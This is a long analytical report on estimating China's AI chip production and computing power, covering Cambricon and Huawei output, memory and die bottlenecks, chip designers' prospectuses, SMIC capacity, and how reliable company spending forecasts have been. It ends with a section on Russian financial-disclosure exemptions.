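Cambricon's quarterly reports give revenue but not the number of chips sold. *Cambricon's Stock Soars to Record High* (Yicai, 2026) reports revenue of 2.9 billion yuan in the first quarter of 2026, up 160% from a year earlier. At the 2025 price, that would be about 49,000 chips, but 2025 showed that the price may have changed. *Cambricon Slides Even as Chinese AI Chipmaker's First-Half Earnings Double* (Zheng, 2026) reports that growth for the half-year was also above 100%.

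Cambricon's growing inventory is one sign of later output. In 2025 the company bought about 7.6 billion yuan of supplies, while the chips it sold had cost 2.9 billion yuan to make. Its inventory nearly tripled to 4.9 billion yuan, mostly because it held more raw materials. At 26,000 yuan a chip, that is equivalent to about 190,000 Siyuan 590s. Cambricon still needs another company to finish the chips, and TrendForce cites reports that it had supply disruptions in late 2025 and that its next chip, the Siyuan 690, was delayed from the end of that year to the second half of 2026.

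### Checking the count against customers

The unnamed customer behind 79% of Cambricon's revenue in 2024 gives a way to test the count of 25,000 chips for that year.

Cambricon's *2024年年度报告* (2025) gives revenue of 1,174 million yuan, of which its largest customer paid about 929 million, or 79%. Press reports identify this customer as ByteDance and say it bought about 20,000 Siyuan 590s in 2024. That is 80% of the 25,042-chip total, almost the same as the customer's share of revenue. ByteDance would have paid about 46,450 yuan per chip, close to Epoch's average of 46,560.

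The agreement is close, but it depends on two press reports, and if a reporter calculated the 20,000 figure from the 79% figure, the check is circular. The agreement also limits Epoch's explanation for the price rise, because a buyer with a large discount should have a bigger share of the chips than of the revenue. ByteDance may well have paid less per chip than buyers did a year later, but it doesn't seem to have paid less than other buyers in 2024.

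Nobody can repeat the check for 2025. Cambricon's five largest customers provided 88.66% of its revenue that year, and four of them were new. The one long-standing customer ranked third, with purchases of about 1.24 billion yuan, or roughly 21,000 chips at the average price. If that customer is ByteDance, its direct purchases barely grew while Cambricon's total sales more than quadrupled. But Cambricon does not name the new customers, and some may be server makers that buy on ByteDance's behalf.

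### The estimates for Huawei

The estimates cover Huawei's Ascend 910B, which has one processor die (the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic), and its 910C, which has two. In Epoch's data, a 910B is about 0.34 H100e and a 910C is about 0.77. The last column below applies those ratios to the other estimates.

| Estimate for 2025 | 910B | 910C | Total | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | not given | not given | up to 200,000 | 68,000 to 154,000 |
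| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | 700,000 | 389,000 |
| Epoch AI | 200,000 | 600,000 | 800,000 | 530,000 |
| SemiAnalysis | 152,000 | 653,000 | 805,000 | 555,000 |

The SemiAnalysis figures come from *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025). Its chip count is 15% higher than Bernstein's, but its computing power figure is 43% higher, because the two firms disagree about how many of the chips were 910Cs.

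Epoch favors SemiAnalysis's estimate for the 910C because SemiAnalysis published far more detail, whereas Epoch knows the Bernstein and Commerce figures only from news reports. That is a fair reason, but it makes Epoch's estimate, and ChinaTalk's after it, depend heavily on one research firm. Epoch's figures have also risen considerably. In July 2025, Blablová and Rahman cited reports that Huawei had made 200,000 chips in 2024 and was aiming for 400,000 in 2025. Epoch now estimates 450,000 for 2024 and 800,000 for 2025.

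As a rough test, Huawei's reported revenue seems too low for the higher estimates. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that Huawei's AI chips brought in $7.5 billion in 2025. Spread over 805,000 chips, that is about $9,300 each. Blablová and Rahman put the price of a 910B at about $16,000, and their figures imply about $26,000 for a 910C. At those prices, the chips SemiAnalysis estimates would have brought in about $19 billion, and those Bernstein estimates nearly $15 billion. The reported revenue would equal sales of only about 290,000 910Cs, close to the 300,000 that Bloomberg reported for that year.

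Huawei may have sold its chips well below list price, though it had little apparent reason to while customers were short of them. A better explanation is that Huawei kept many Ascends for its own cloud business, which runs hundreds of thousands of them. The $7.5 billion is also an unaudited press figure. Still, it is a reason to think that 800,000 is nearer the top of the plausible range than the middle.

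### Why the estimates differ

Much of the gap between 200,000 and 805,000 probably comes from where the dies were made. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, gave Congress the lower figure in June 2025 as the upper limit of Huawei's production capacity. Epoch suggests that his figure may cover only chips made entirely within China's own supply chain. Huawei also had a large stock of dies from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips.

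TSMC was not supposed to make chips for Huawei. Its customer on paper was Sophgo, another Chinese firm, but engineers who took the chips apart found that they matched Huawei's. TSMC stopped the shipments and reported the matter to the authorities. Blablová and Rahman put the total at over 2 million dies, and Patel and colleagues at more than 2.9 million.

By SemiAnalysis's estimates, Huawei needed about 2 million dies for its output in 2024 and 2025, with 550,000 for 2024 and 1.46 million for 2025. TSMC's dies could have supplied nearly all of them. So it is quite possible that Huawei shipped four times as many Ascends in 2025 as China could make on its own, even if China could make no more than 200,000. An Epoch AI report on Huawei, updated in September 2026, cites a teardown of the 910C that found TSMC dies and memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix.

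The memory also came from a stockpile. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor. The US announced controls on HBM on 2 December 2024 and enforced them from 31 December. According to Patel and colleagues, Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China between those dates, and China obtained 13 million in all. Each 910C uses eight stacks, so 13 million is enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs.

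Defects widen the range further. A standard wafer, the disc on which a factory prints chips, has room for about 80 dies of the 910C's size. If Huawei gets 5,000 wafers a month from SMIC, which makes its dies in China, that is 4.8 million dies a year before defects. Fewer than half of SMIC's advanced dies reportedly work, compared with about 90% at TSMC. About a quarter of 910Cs then fail when the factory joins two dies and the memory into one package, according to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS.

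| Share of dies that work | Good dies | 910Cs after packaging losses |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 960,000 | 360,000 |
| 50% | 2.4 million | 900,000 |

The same wafers give 360,000 chips or 900,000, and no company publishes the share that decides between them.

Analysts may also assign the same chip to different years. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* cites a JPMorgan estimate that SMIC takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Ascend, against about three months for similar chips at TSMC. At that pace, SMIC would have started in 2024 many of the Ascends it finished in 2025. Estimates of dies can also differ from estimates of finished chips. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, but they counted only 805,000 finished Ascends that year because there was not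 enough memory for the rest.

Even a correct count would not show how well the chips perform. Researchers at DeepSeek found that a 910C performs about 60% as well as an H100, below the 0.77 H100e that its specifications suggest. McGuire uses the DeepSeek result to argue that Nvidia's H200 would be far better for training than anything China can make.

### Memory as the limit, and Epoch's forecast

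The number of chips Huawei can finish is the smaller of two amounts:

chips = the lesser of (good dies ÷ dies per chip) and (memory stacks ÷ stacks per chip)

China was short of dies until 2025. Patel and colleagues now think that SMIC can make enough dies and that memory limits production. They expected CXMT, the main Chinese source of memory, to produce about 2 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 of Huawei's 910C chips. They estimated that Huawei could make over 5 million that year if it had enough memory.

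Epoch's forecast for 2026 is 1.5 million Ascends, five or six times what CXMT's stacks alone would allow. Epoch gets there by adding up each source of memory:

| Chip | Memory | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | slower memory, not HBM | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | remaining foreign stockpile, and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

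Half of the total is the 950PR, which Huawei designed to work without HBM. Patel and colleagues had dismissed this option in 2025 because slower memory does not suit the leading models. To get around this, Huawei intends the chip for reading users' prompts, which takes a lot of arithmetic but depends less on memory speed than writing replies does.

The 950 is also slower than its predecessor, the 910C, in 8-bit arithmetic, at about 0.5 times the speed of an H100 compared with 0.77 times. Huawei therefore makes nearly 90% more chips in 2026 than in 2025, but their total computing power rises by only about two-thirds, from 530,000 to 880,000 H100e.

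Epoch expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million chips in 2026, with the combined computing power of about 23 million H100s. Huawei would make a quarter as many chips, with less than 4% of Nvidia's total computing power, or at most 6% at the ends of Epoch's ranges. If Huawei could use only Chinese-made memory, its share would be around 1% through 2028.

Huawei compares slightly better with Nvidia on memory speed, a measure suited to running models. Epoch estimates that, using only Chinese memory, Huawei's output by this measure will be 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 3.2% in 2028. It assumes that Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM falls from 75% in 2026 to 65% in 2028 as Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba take a larger share.

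Epoch and SemiAnalysis forecast similar numbers of chips with Chinese HBM (240,000 and 250,000 to 300,000), but Epoch takes CXMT's capacity from SemiAnalysis, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Besides memory, factory capacity is also a bottleneck for Huawei and Cambricon, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs*.

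### What the prospectuses add

Several smaller designers have applied to list since 2025, and their prospectuses have replaced guesses with company figures. ChinaTalk gives these totals, most of them up to about the middle of 2025:

| Designer | Chips shipped | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Kunlunxin (estimate) | 200,000 | 25,800 |
| Enflame | 80,000 | 15,000 |
| Iluvatar | 53,000 | 9,600 |
| MetaX | 25,000 | 6,100 |
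| Moore Threads | 25,000 | 3,750 |
| Biren | 12,000 | 2,300 |

Without Kunlunxin, the five companies have shipped 195,000 chips, with combined computing power equal to about 37,000 H100s. That is about 7% of the computing power Epoch estimates Huawei produced in 2025 alone, so a 50% error in any of these rows would barely change the national total.

Kunlunxin, Baidu's chip unit, matters more than the others but has revealed less. Baidu announced in January 2026 that Kunlunxin had applied confidentially to list in Hong Kong, a procedure that lets a company keep its prospectus private at first. The 200,000 figure is an outside estimate.

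Unit totals in a prospectus need the same care as Cambricon's. Iluvatar reported delivering more than 52,000 chips to over 290 customers by the end of June 2025, but that total combines training and inference models with very different speeds. Moore Threads had revenue of 1.5 billion yuan in 2025, up 243%, according to TrendForce. Dividing that revenue by a chip price would overstate the number of AI chips sold, because the company also sells gaming cards and complete clusters with servers and networking.

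Most of these companies depend on very few buyers. Moore Threads' five largest customers provided 98% of its revenue in the first half of 2025, and Biren's provided nearly as much. Enflame's prospectus names its main customer, which lets outsiders match a Chinese buyer with a Chinese seller unusually closely. Tencent, its backer, accounted for about 72% of Enflame's revenue of 540 million yuan in the first nine months of 2025. Tencent therefore spent some 390 million yuan on Enflame's products, directly or through server makers, which was well under 1% of its total capital expenditure of 59.6 billion yuan over the same months.

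Questions from a stock exchange can lead a company to disclose more. The Shanghai exchange sent Enflame a list of questions on 11 February 2026, starting with the company's products and competition. Enflame's reply, prepared with help from its bankers, lawyers and auditor, came out in April. It uses a separate typeface for passages that Enflame changed in the prospectus, so readers can see what changed after the questioning.

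Companies describe supply risk in general terms. Cambricon tells shareholders that it and some subsidiaries are on the US Entity List, that the listing threatens the stability of its supply chain, and that changing suppliers would be costly. It does not say how many chips it would lose. It does disclose that 55% of its purchases, about 4.2 billion yuan, came from one unnamed supplier. Epoch identifies SMIC as the maker of Cambricon's chips. If SMIC is the supplier, Cambricon provided about 6% of SMIC's 2025 revenue.

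Biren's history shows how much supply risk can matter. In 2022 it announced the BR100, which on paper did slightly more 16-bit operations per second than an H100. US rules then cut Biren off from TSMC, and it never made the BR100 in large quantities.

CXMT's application to list in Shanghai matters more than any of these, because CXMT's memory supply limits Huawei's chip production. The auditor concluded that CXMT's accounts for 2023 to 2025 present its finances fairly in all material respects. But CXMT mostly sells ordinary memory for computers and phones, and its prospectus does not give the number of HBM stacks it makes. Epoch expects only about 9% of CXMT's wafer capacity to go to HBM in 2026. CXMT's revenue could therefore rise or fall sharply with memory prices while its supply to Huawei moved in the opposite direction.

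### SMIC's capacity

SMIC publishes its capacity, utilisation (the share of capacity in use) and revenue every quarter. In September 2025 it could process about 1.02 million wafers a month, measured in 8-inch equivalents, and was using 95.8% of that capacity.

These figures cover everything from power chips to phone processors. Until early 2022 SMIC also divided its revenue by process generation, and the most advanced category, 28 nanometres and finer, provided nearly a fifth of wafer revenue in late 2021. SMIC now divides revenue by wafer size and chip use. In July 2022 the research firm TechInsights reported that SMIC was making 7-nanometre chips, the class needed for AI chips, but SMIC has not given a figure for them since.

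SMIC's total capacity doesn't show how many AI chips it makes. Patel and colleagues put its capacity for chips of 7 nanometres and below at 45,000 12-inch wafers a month at the end of 2025. SMIC reports capacity in 8-inch equivalents, and a 12-inch wafer counts as 2.25 of those, so this is about 101,000 wafers a month, a tenth of the total. If SMIC doubled its Ascend production from 5,000 12-inch wafers a month to 10,000, its published capacity would rise by 1%, or not at all if it took the wafers from phone chips.

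Utilisation is no better a guide, because it doesn't show which chips a factory is making. Patel and colleagues think SMIC has given Huawei's Ascend chips a fairly small part of its advanced production lines, since smaller phone processors yield better and make more business sense. They also expect Huawei to open its own factories, whose output may never appear in SMIC's figures.

### Toolmakers' sales to China

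One step further up the chain, four foreign companies sell much of the machinery that Chinese chip factories use. All four are listed and report China's share of their sales:

| Toolmaker | Earlier year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| ASML (Netherlands), new and used machines | 41% in 2024 | 33% in 2025 |
| Applied Materials (US) | 37%, year to October 2024 | 30%, year to October 2025 |
| Lam Research (US) | 42%, year to June 2024 | 34%, year to June 2025 |
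| Tokyo Electron (Japan) | 44%, year to March 2024 | just over 40%, year to March 2025 |

In 2025 the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party combined such figures in a report, *Selling the Forges of the Future*. It found that Chinese customers bought $38 billion of tools in 2024 from these four companies and a fifth, KLA. That was 39% of the five companies' sales and 66% more than in 2022, when the US began its broad controls. The committee used the rise to argue that the US and its allies should adopt much wider restrictions.

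Patel and colleagues use the same kind of disclosure to explain how the purchases continued. The US usually exempts Dutch and Japanese companies from its tool controls and expects their governments to adopt similar ones, which can take six months or never happen. In the meantime, Chinese factories place rush orders. They also estimate that Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking tools in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. Toolmakers' tables don't show this figure because they don't separate Huawei from other buyers in China.

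The sales figures are good evidence for the committee's point that controls had not stopped the trade, but they are a poor measure of AI chip output. The first problem is timing. A factory has to install and test a new machine before using it, and an Ascend then takes another eight months to make. Companies also buy tools early. CXMT stockpiled several years' worth in 2024 because it expected the US to blacklist it. The fall in China's share of tool sales in 2025 therefore doesn't mean that Chinese chip output fell that year, and tools bought during the 2024 peak may still be adding to output in 2027.

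Tool sales to China also cover far more than AI chips. They include equipment for factories that foreign companies such as Samsung run there, for memory plants, and for the many Chinese factories that make simple chips for cars and appliances. SMIC's total capital expenditure in 2024, including buildings, was $7.3 billion. That is less than a fifth of the $38 billion in tool sales, and only part of it paid for production lines that can make AI chips.

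## Have companies' forecasts come true?

Sales, spending and output figures describe what companies have already done. Anyone estimating how much computing power China will have in 2028 also needs their plans and predictions, which have a mixed record:

| Date | Forecast | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Alibaba will invest "at least RMB 380 billion" in cloud and AI over three years | 190 billion spent by June 2026; on course to exceed the plan |
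| March 2025 | Tencent's 2025 capex will be a "low teens" percentage of revenue | About 10.5% |
| May 2025 | Tencent has enough chips to train "a few more generations" of models | New models kept coming, but Tencent also rented foreign chips |
| May 2025 | Nvidia will lose "approximately $8.0 billion" of H20 sales in one quarter | It sold no H20s in China that quarter |
| June 2025 | China's chip stocks will last until at least the first half of 2026 (VNET, a data-centre company) | Data centres kept growing, but Tencent ran short of chips in 2025 |
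| August 2025 | Nvidia could sell $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s next quarter | About $60 million under all the licences |
| August 2025 | Cambricon's 2025 revenue will be 5 billion to 7 billion yuan | 6.5 billion |
| December 2025 | Cambricon will deliver 500,000 AI chips in 2026 (press report) | Roughly 100,000 in the first half |
| August 2026 | Alibaba's AI revenue will approach $10 billion a year next quarter | It passed $10 billion |
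| September 2026 | Alibaba will have more than 20 gigawatts of data centres by 2032 | In November it said it might lower the target |

If a company always spends 20% less than it forecast, a reader can correct for that bias, but not for 20% misses that are sometimes high and sometimes low. The reason for a shortfall also matters. If the company spent less because it wanted fewer chips, its domestic rivals may have bought them, but if nobody could get the chips, the whole country has fewer.

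### Alibaba's three-year plan

When Alibaba (2025) announced the plan in February 2025, it said the sum was more than it had spent on AI and cloud computing in the previous ten years. Its notice to the Hong Kong exchange labelled the plan a forward-looking statement, which gives the company some protection if the plan fails.

TechNode's *Alibaba CEO says AI bubble unlikely in next three years* (2025) reports that Alibaba acknowledged its 380 billion yuan plan might now look small given customer demand. By May 2026 the company expected to exceed the plan, according to KrASIA's *Alibaba’s AI cloud gains ask investors to look past profit decline*.

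The best check came in August 2026. In that month's earnings call, transcribed in Statementdog's *阿里巴巴 (BABA) 2027 Q1 法說會逐字稿*, managers said that Alibaba had spent 190 billion yuan by the end of June. That was half the planned spending in 45% of the planned time, which they called broadly in line with expectations.

Alibaba's capital spending in the June and September quarters of 2026 totalled more than 118 billion yuan, or 31% of its three-year, 380 billion yuan plan in a sixth of the time. If all of the September quarter's spending counts towards the plan, the total so far is about 240 billion yuan. Alibaba could then halve its quarterly spending and still reach 380 billion by February 2028. At the September quarter's pace, it would get there around June 2027.

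Alibaba's plan has so far been a good guide to its spending, though the planned figure looks too low. It has been a weaker guide to computing power, because part of the extra money went on higher component prices.

Managers also warned in August against multiplying the June quarter's spending by four to estimate annual spending, because equipment deliveries are uneven. They were right, as spending fell by a quarter in the next three months. AlphaSense's *Alibaba Group Holding Ltd Earnings* records that they again attributed the change to the timing of purchases.

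In April 2020 Alibaba said it would invest 200 billion yuan in cloud infrastructure over three years, as Zheping Huang's *Alibaba will invest $28 billion in the cloud* (2020) reported. The whole group's capital spending, including warehouses and offices, was only about 130 billion yuan in the three financial years to March 2023. Unless the plan also included running costs, Alibaba missed its target by at least a third. Broad US chip controls began only in the last six months of that period, so they can't explain much of the shortfall. Slower cloud growth and the Chinese government's regulatory campaign are more likely causes.

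### Why Tencent spent less than it planned

Tencent said in March 2025 that its capital spending for the year would be a low-teens percentage of revenue. In November it told analysts that it would spend less than that, though still more than in 2024. In the end it spent about 79 billion yuan. If "low teens" means 11% to 13%, that was 4% to 19% less than forecast.

Martin Lau, Tencent's president, said the reason was the supply of AI chips and that the company had not changed its AI strategy. Its accounts support this explanation. In the quarter to September 2025, Tencent had free cash flow of 58.5 billion yuan and capital spending of only 13 billion, so it could easily have paid for more chips. When supply improved, it spent more in the first nine months of 2026 than in the previous two years combined.

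An analyst relying on the March 2025 guidance would have overestimated Tencent's new computing power for 2025, and extrapolating from the shortfall would have far underestimated it for 2026. Chip supply changed abruptly in both directions, and Tencent's managers had little control over it.

### Claims that stockpiles would last

In 2024, cloud providers and telecom operators told the Chinese magazine *Caijing* that they had enough computing power for the short term but not the long term, ChinaTalk reported. Some engineers expected the surplus to end by mid-2025.

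After the US blocked the H20 in April 2025, companies gave more reassuring accounts. Tencent made its claim about "a few more generations" the next month. In June, analysts at the investment bank Jefferies relayed VNET's view that China had enough chips for another year of data-centre growth, according to Dow Jones' *China's AI Industry Is Booming* (2025). VNET rents out data-centre space, so it had an interest in telling investors that growth would continue.

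Growth did continue, with Alibaba's cloud revenue rising 45% in the quarter to June 2026, its fastest pace in 22 quarters. But the stockpile doesn't explain all of this growth, because Chinese companies were also using domestic chips, smuggled chips and chips rented abroad. By November 2025 Tencent was short of chips, and Alibaba's managers also cited supply constraints, according to MarketBeat's *Alibaba Group Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025).

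Tencent's claim is harder to judge because the company gave neither the number of chips nor the size of a "generation". Training occupies chips only temporarily, so a company with a fixed stock can nearly always train another model if it is willing to wait. If each new model needs three times as much computation as the last, a company that trained one in two months would need six months for the next and eighteen for the one after. It could truthfully say in 2025 that it had enough chips for several generations, and in 2026 that the next would take longer.

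A stockpile claim is useful only if it comes with a number of chips and a rate of use. None of these did.

### Nvidia and Cambricon

Nvidia's forecasts for its next quarter have been accurate but slightly low. In May 2025 it predicted revenue of $45 billion and earned $46.7 billion. In August it predicted $54 billion and earned $57 billion. These errors of 4% and 6% look like ordinary caution, because beating a forecast pleases investors.

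Nvidia's forecast that it would lose $8 billion of H20 sales can't be checked directly, because nobody can observe what it would have sold. The nearest comparison is the previous quarter, when Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s and could not ship another $2.5 billion. The forecast was 13% higher than that $7.1 billion total. At $11,400 a chip, $8 billion would have bought about 700,000 H20s, with the computing power of about 105,000 H100s. That is nearly a quarter of all the foreign computing power China has legally bought. It may overstate a normal quarter's purchases, because Chinese companies probably ordered extra chips while they expected a ban.

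In August 2025, Nvidia's finance chief said H20 sales could reach $2 billion to $5 billion if political obstacles eased. They didn't, and even the low end was more than 30 times what Nvidia eventually earned from the licences. Nvidia had left those sales out of its formal revenue forecast, so an analyst who used the forecast would have been right about China. Using the finance chief's figure instead would have added at least 26,000 H100e that never arrived.

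Cambricon's record shows a similar split between formal guidance and other statements. Its 2025 revenue fell well inside the range it had forecast in a company filing, but the range was wide and the company already had 2.9 billion yuan of revenue when it published the forecast. The target of 500,000 chips, including about 300,000 of the Siyuan 590 and its successor, the 690, came from a Bloomberg report that cited unnamed people. Cambricon publicly said that media reports contained false information about its products, customers and expected capacity.

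Cambricon's revenue in the first half of 2026 was more than double the 2.9 billion yuan of a year earlier. At the 2025 price per chip, that revenue equals about 98,000 chips or somewhat more. To reach 500,000 for the year, the company would have to deliver about four times as many in the second half. It may come closer if the 500,000 includes cheaper chips, but a 2026 forecast of 500,000 Siyuan 590s would probably be far too high.

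### The American comparison

The large American cloud companies can buy as many Nvidia chips as Nvidia will sell them, so their record shows how capital spending forecasts perform without export controls. These are the forecasts each company gave at the start of the year, from their own results announcements:

| Company and year | Opening forecast | Actual | Difference from the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
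| Meta, 2024 | $30 billion to $37 billion | $39.2 billion | +17% |
| Meta, 2025 | $60 billion to $65 billion | $72.2 billion | +16% |
| Alphabet, 2025 | about $75 billion | $91.4 billion | +22% |
| Amazon, 2025 | about $105 billion | about $130 billion | +24% |

Every forecast of capital spending was too low, by about 20% on average. At the start of 2026, Meta forecast $115 billion to $135 billion for the year, Alphabet $175 billion to $185 billion and Amazon about $200 billion, and all three have since raised their forecasts. In July 2025, Microsoft expected its capital spending to grow more slowly in the coming financial year than in the last one, but by October it expected faster growth.

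Companies' tendency to forecast too low seems to come from the boom, so adding 20% to every forecast could mislead. In October 2022 Meta predicted it would spend $34 billion to $39 billion in 2023, then cut the figure several times and spent $28.1 billion. Adding 20% to the midpoint of the original forecast would have overestimated its spending by 56%.

Accounting researchers have studied profit forecasts much more than forecasts of capital spending. *Do Managers Always Know Better?* (Hutton, Lee and Shu, 2012) compared managers' profit forecasts with those of outside analysts. Managers did better on company-specific matters, while analysts did better when a company's results moved with the wider economy. By analogy, Alibaba's managers should know more than anyone about their server orders, but they probably know no better than outsiders what the US Commerce Department will do next.

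Jayaraman and Wu (2020), in *Should I Stay or Should I Grow?*, found that after managers forecast capital spending, they adjusted it according to how the share price reacted. A published plan is therefore partly a way to test investors' reaction, and actual spending can differ from it without anyone having made a mistake.

### Testing the November 2026 forecasts

The US rule on chips in foreign data centres led companies to make new forecasts, and analysts will be able to check most of them by the end of 2028.

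Alibaba revised its plans the most. China Daily's *Alibaba targets 20 GW of global data-center capacity by 2032* (2026) reported that Wu announced the target of more than 20 gigawatts on 22 September. At CoreWeave's 1,472 watts per chip, that could power 13.6 million H100s, nearly five times ChinaTalk's estimate for all of China today, though Alibaba's data centres also hold ordinary servers and less efficient chips. Fifty-eight days later, Wu told analysts that the target and the spending behind it might come down. According to TMTPost's *吴泳铭：建设超过20GW规模全球数据中心的目标可能下调*, Wu blamed changes in computing policy around the world and said Alibaba would invest more actively in Chinese chips.

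Alibaba's cloud growth was 53% in the quarter to September 2026, and the company forecasts a slowdown to between 30% and 45%. Accounts of the call differ on the timing. Caixin reports that the slowdown will come "next year", while Yicai Global's *China’s Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power* (2026) places it in the financial year that starts in April 2027, with growth returning to more than 50% in the second half of 2028. The September quarter of 2027 falls within both periods, so it is the best one for checking the forecast. The cloud division earned 61 billion yuan in the same quarter of 2026, so the forecast implies 79 billion to 88 billion yuan.

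A result in that range would mean Alibaba's revenue forecast was correct, but it would not show how much the company's computing power had grown. Revenue growth of 44% might come from selling 44% more computing, or from selling 20% more at prices 20% higher. Alibaba has said it has strong pricing power while chips are scarce. A result below 79 billion yuan would suggest that T-Head's chips are late or that the rule has cut off more foreign chips than Alibaba expected.

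中财网 reports that T-Head is due to start mass production of the V900 chip in the first quarter of 2027 and to offer large clusters of them commercially in the second. Alibaba said that T-Head had shipped 470,000 AI chips in total by February 2026, according to moomoo's *Alibaba Group Q3 FY2026 earnings conference call*. If Alibaba updates that total, analysts can calculate how many chips T-Head has shipped since then. They will also need to know how many of each model it has shipped, because the V900 is three times as fast as its predecessor.

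Accounts of the call conflict on whether T-Head's chips can train the largest models. Ganglani quotes Wu saying that the current chips already can, while Yicai Global reports that Wu expects them to be able to by the first quarter of 2027. Interpreters or reporters may have changed the tense. The clearest proof that they can would be a large Qwen model that Alibaba says it trained entirely on T-Head chips, with enough technical detail for outsiders to judge the claim.

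Alibaba's forecasts for 2028 put pressure on each other. Its managers expect spending to peak in 2027 and the first half of 2028, and cash flow to turn positive in the second half, when growth is also meant to pass 50%. In August they had given analysts a simple rule for combining growth with positive cash flow. If equipment pays for itself in *P* years, equipment worth *K* brings in *K*/*P* a year. Increasing the stock by a fraction *g* costs *gK*. Cash flow is therefore positive when:

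*g* < 1/*P*

If the equipment takes three years to pay for itself, as they estimated, growth has to stay below 33%. If it takes two and a half years, growth can reach 40%. Growth of 50% requires the equipment to pay for itself within two years, the most optimistic figure they mentioned. Profits from online shopping could cover a gap, and cloud revenue can grow faster than the equipment behind it if prices rise. Still, if Alibaba's growth recovers while its cash flow stays negative, its chips are probably taking longer to pay for themselves than it hoped.

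Alibaba also kept its target of $100 billion a year in cloud revenue from outside customers by 2030. AI products brought in 17.9 billion yuan last quarter, which was 49% of its recurring revenue from those customers, so that recurring revenue is about $22 billion a year. Reaching $100 billion would take average growth of about 46% a year for four years. If revenue grew 30% to 45% in the first year, it would have to grow an average of 47% to 52% a year over the next three. Alibaba would therefore be very unlikely to reach the 2030 target if it missed the recovery in 2028.

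Tencent's forecasts are harder to test. James Mitchell claimed that the rule would not affect Tencent's cloud business because that business mostly runs finished models. Cloud revenue grew 35% in the quarter to September 2026, up from 21% in the quarter before. If growth stays near 35% through 2027, Mitchell was probably right. If it falls sharply while Alibaba and others report strong demand, a chip shortage is the most likely cause. But managers credited the growth partly to renting out AI chips, one of three factors they named, and customers who rent chips to train models may be the first affected by the rule. Tencent's announcement also doesn't give cloud revenue separately, so outsiders have to rely on the growth rate its managers choose to report.

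Lau's warning about the next Hunyuan model gave no release date, so almost any date would fit it. Analysts could compare the time between the current generation, Hy4, and its successor with the time between Hy4 and its predecessor. A longer wait for the successor would support Lau's warning, although companies also delay models for reasons unrelated to chips.

Tencent's spending forecast is firmer. Yicai Global reports that the company expects cash capital spending to stay around its peak through 2027 and then probably fall. Payments were 65 billion yuan in the last quarter, so payments close to that level in each quarter of 2027 would confirm the forecast. A sudden drop during 2027 would resemble 2025, especially if Tencent still had plenty of cash.

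### Which forecasts to rely on

Forecasts of the next quarter's revenue deserve the most weight, since most of the orders already exist when companies make them. Nvidia's were within 6% of actual revenue, and Alibaba correctly predicted both faster cloud growth and the level of its AI revenue one quarter ahead. A filed range for annual revenue, such as Cambricon's, deserves nearly as much weight when the company publishes it halfway through the year.

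Capital spending plans are useful forecasts of how much a company will spend. American companies' record suggests a margin of error of about 25% in either direction for a single year. Forecasts for a Chinese company should allow for a larger shortfall, because it can have the money and still be unable to get the chips. Multi-year plans are useful mainly for showing the direction of spending. Alibaba is on course to exceed its current plan by a wide margin, but it seems to have fallen short of its 2020 plan by at least a third.

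Product schedules and production targets should get much less weight until a company reports how many chips it has shipped. Claims about stockpiles, and forecasts that depend on what the US or Chinese government will allow, deserve almost no weight as single numbers. Analysts would do better to make two estimates, one assuming the November rule stays in force and one assuming the US relaxes it.

Even a perfect spending forecast would leave a wide range of possible chip counts. If Alibaba's spending peaks in 2027, it should at least match the pace of the last two quarters, or about 236 billion yuan for the year. Under the assumptions used earlier for Tencent, that would buy between 310,000 and 850,000 H100e. The top of that range is 2.7 times the bottom, a much wider gap than the American companies' forecast errors of about a fifth.

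## What can be learned about Russia and the Gulf states

For years, analysts could study China's AI compute using disclosures from both the listed companies buying AI chips there and the listed American companies supplying them. For Russia, they now have only the buyers' disclosures. For the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, they rely mostly on suppliers' disclosures, because state-linked companies that don't publish accounts do most of the building there.

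### What Russian companies may withhold

On 12 March 2022, just over two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, a government decree allowed companies that issue shares or bonds to publish no disclosures at all. In December the government extended a similar exemption for consolidated accounts to keep "unfriendly countries" from using the accounts for sanctions, according to the news agency Interfax's *Russian companies permitted not to disclose consolidated financial reports* (2022).

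The blanket exemption ended in July 2023. Its replacement, Resolution 1102, requires companies to publish a balance sheet and income statement again, according to Interfax's *Resolution signed with list of confidential corporate info, grounds for restricting disclosure* (2023). Sanctioned companies and some others can still leave out details of their counterparties, subsidiaries and purchases, which are almost the only information in their accounts that could show where they got their chips.

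Russia's main business lobby, the RSPP, wanted companies to be fully exempt from financial disclosure again. It warned that outsiders could use published accounts to work out which critical processes depended on parallel imports (goods brought in without the maker's permission), according to Interfax's *RSPP asks PM to allow businesses not to disclose financials*.

In November 2023 President Putin let 46 organisations, including the oil company Rosneft, decide for themselves what to publish (Interfax's *Putin grants Rosneft, number of other organizations right to determine list* (2023)). A year later that number had grown to 118 (Meduza's *Putin authorizes five more companies to bypass public financial disclosure requirements* (2024)). Banks must publish financial reports, but until the end of 2026 they can leave out anything that might attract sanctions (Interfax's *CBR to extend banks'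 right not to disclose information* (2025)).

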